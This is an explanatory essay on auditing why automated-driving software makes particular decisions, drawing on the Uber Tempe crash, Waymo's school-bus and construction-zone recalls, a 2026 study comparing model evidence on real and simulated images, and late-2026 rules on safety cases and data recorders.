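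The official cause concerns people and organisations more than labels. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent, all of which the board traced to a poor safety culture. The board also cited the pedestrian's impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk and weak state oversight. It recommended safety plans, better monitoring of safety drivers and review of test applications, but did not ask developers to explain labels.

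### A school bus that the car had already stopped for

Waymo's recent recalls show how hard it still is to locate a fault from outside. In 2025 its driverless cars began passing stopped school buses. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation that October after media reports. Waymo filed its own account with NHTSA that December, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

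According to the filing, the cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had a rule against blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses, and it sometimes determined that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. The rule wasn't new, but an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software then began applying the rule in the wrong situations. A heat map of the bus would have been little help to an engineer, because the error was in what the software inferred about the bus.

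Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles in November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes no crash and reports that six vehicles passed the bus, most with human drivers.

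In that case, the stored question and answer are better evidence about the decision than any image explanation. The human reply was wrong, which also shows a weakness in using people to check labels. The record doesn't show why the software needed to send the question, or whether the vehicle would have stayed stopped without a reply.

The January incident shows why a regulator has to test an explanation against what happens next. It doesn't prove that Waymo's account of the earlier incidents was wrong, because a different fault can produce the same violation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the software update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson,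 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citations since March.

Other recalls involve faults at different points between detecting a hazard and responding to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that may detect a flooded lane on a fast road but respond too weakly, slowing down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into motorway construction zones, including seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day. Waymo says this happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

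That "and/or" covers two different repairs: engineers need to improve the software's perception if it didn't recognise the zone, and change how it ranks hazards if it did. Waymo's update did both, which is sensible for safety but means outsiders can't tell which fault caused each incident. The logs could show which if they recorded whether the software had labelled the zone before the car entered it. The problem also came back in some form. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

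### Testing the reasons before release

Waymo's August 2025 release suggests one way to use explanations to catch such faults before the software reaches the road. Engineers could replay the same recorded scenes through the old and new versions before each release, and compare both the decisions and the rules behind them. A rise in decisions based on "blocking a priority vehicle" beside stopped school buses would have been a warning, even if the cars still waited in most of those scenes.

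Much testing takes place in simulators, where a detector may rely on different cues than it does on the road. It might recognize a real pedestrian by her head and shoulders, but a simulated one by the unnaturally sharp edge around her. It would then pass the simulated test for a reason that doesn't apply on the road.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) propose a way to look for this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They started with 96 real street photographs that have matching computer-graphics scenes, and used each of ten image generators to make a synthetic counterpart of every photograph. They then ran three fixed models on the real and synthetic images. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area, and one finds lane lines.

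For each image, their method searches for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change most are the decisive ones. The method averages the resulting map over a 16 by 16 grid and compares the real and synthetic versions square by square:

distance = (1/256) Σ (real value − synthetic value)²

A large distance suggests that the model relied on different parts of the two images. A second version of the measure groups the decisive pixels by what they show, such as road, poles or sky, so that an engineer can see which of these gained or lost influence.

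#### What the comparison found

Ten generators, 96 photographs and three models gave 2,880 comparisons. Safaei and colleagues flagged 426 of them (14.8%) because the synthetic image seemed good by the usual measures but the decisive regions differed unusually strongly. If the rankings by image quality and by difference in decisive regions had been unrelated, the expected share would have been 13.5%, so the excess is only about 37 comparisons.

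Similar outputs were a poor sign that the models had used similar evidence. If they were a reliable sign, the correlation between output agreement and the distance between the evidence would be close to −1. It was 0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. A tester who checks only the outputs therefore learns very little about whether these models used the same parts of both images.

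But many of the flagged cases are not clear examples of a right answer reached for a wrong reason, because "good" here means good compared with the other synthetic images, most of which did badly. The drivable areas the model marked in the real and synthetic images had an average IoU of only about 0.45. For lane lines, the average agreement score was 0.12, and one of the paper's examples of high agreement scored 0.20. A better generator would give a fairer test of how often the evidence behind the model's output changes even when the simulation is convincing.

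A test with a planted cue gives stronger support for the method. Safaei and colleagues trained one copy of the steering model to take its answer from a small patch in the top left corner of the image, and another copy to keep using the road. On 60 test images, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model. The first copy's decisive map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, compared with 0.7 times for the second copy's. The first copy's distance from the original was also 2.1 times the second's. So the method detected a difference in evidence that didn't show in the outputs. A similar test for the other two models didn't work.

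The results also depend on the explanation method, as they did in the faithfulness tests for heat maps. When Safaei and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple gradient maps, the two methods ranked the drivable-area cases similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlations were only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines, so an engineer shouldn't reject a particular simulated scene based on one method. Training the generators to reduce the distance brought no significant improvement.

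The whole comparison took about 50 minutes on one graphics card, which is fast enough for routine use. Safaei and colleagues recommend using it to pick out scenes for closer inspection, and warn that a small distance doesn't show that a system is safe. They didn't test an object detector or a hazard label, so its value for finding pedestrians is still unknown.

### What the rules require in late 2026

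Rules on automated driving now commonly require companies, in some form, to argue that their systems are safe, record what happened, and report incidents. Few rules require them to explain a particular label.

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization help companies make the safety argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's sensing or design isn't good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash fits that description well, since Uber's system logged no sensor or system failure on the trip. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and both concern the safety of a system rather than the reason for one output.

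On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Countries must write a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own law before it binds manufacturers. According to UN News (2026), the rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, use credible test tools, provide evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it continuously after release. The cars must also carry a data recorder.

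These rules allow explanations but don't require them. For instance, a company could use a comparison like Safaei and colleagues' to support the credibility of its simulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts relied more on the safety argument and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, so how much evidence a company must show will depend partly on how authorities interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance on this that was still in draft during 2026.

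The recording duty is the most useful part for an investigator. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the group working on the recorder approved definitions for "detected objects" in February. A proposed amendment to the draft would also require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, that window would have covered everything from the first detection onwards. But the labels that kept changing there came mostly from lidar, so nobody could have rerun the classification from camera images alone.

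In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026). NHTSA can also send a company detailed questions, as it did over the school buses. Recall filings come closest to requiring reasons, because a company must describe the defect. But the company writes that description in its own words, and it covers a pattern across a whole fleet. The description in the construction-zone recall used "and/or", which was apparently precise enough to meet the requirement.

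The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. The right applies to a list of uses such as hiring and credit, and a car's object labels aren't on the list.

### How much would a better record cost?

CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, objects to the amount of data that the UN rules may require. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), it warns that excessive recording would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

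Storage is less of an obstacle to recording labels than to recording images. Suppose a car tracks 20 objects and stores ten label scores for each, ten times a second, for 14 seconds. That makes 28,000 numbers, or about 0.1 megabytes, while a single uncompressed two-megapixel colour image takes up 6 megabytes. Recording the predicted paths, the tracking history in use and any rule that held back braking would add little. For the Tempe crash, such a record would have shown how close "pedestrian" came to being the chosen label.

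Raw sensor data and a working copy of the old software cost far more to keep, but without them nobody can remove the bicycle from the scan and check whether the label would have changed.
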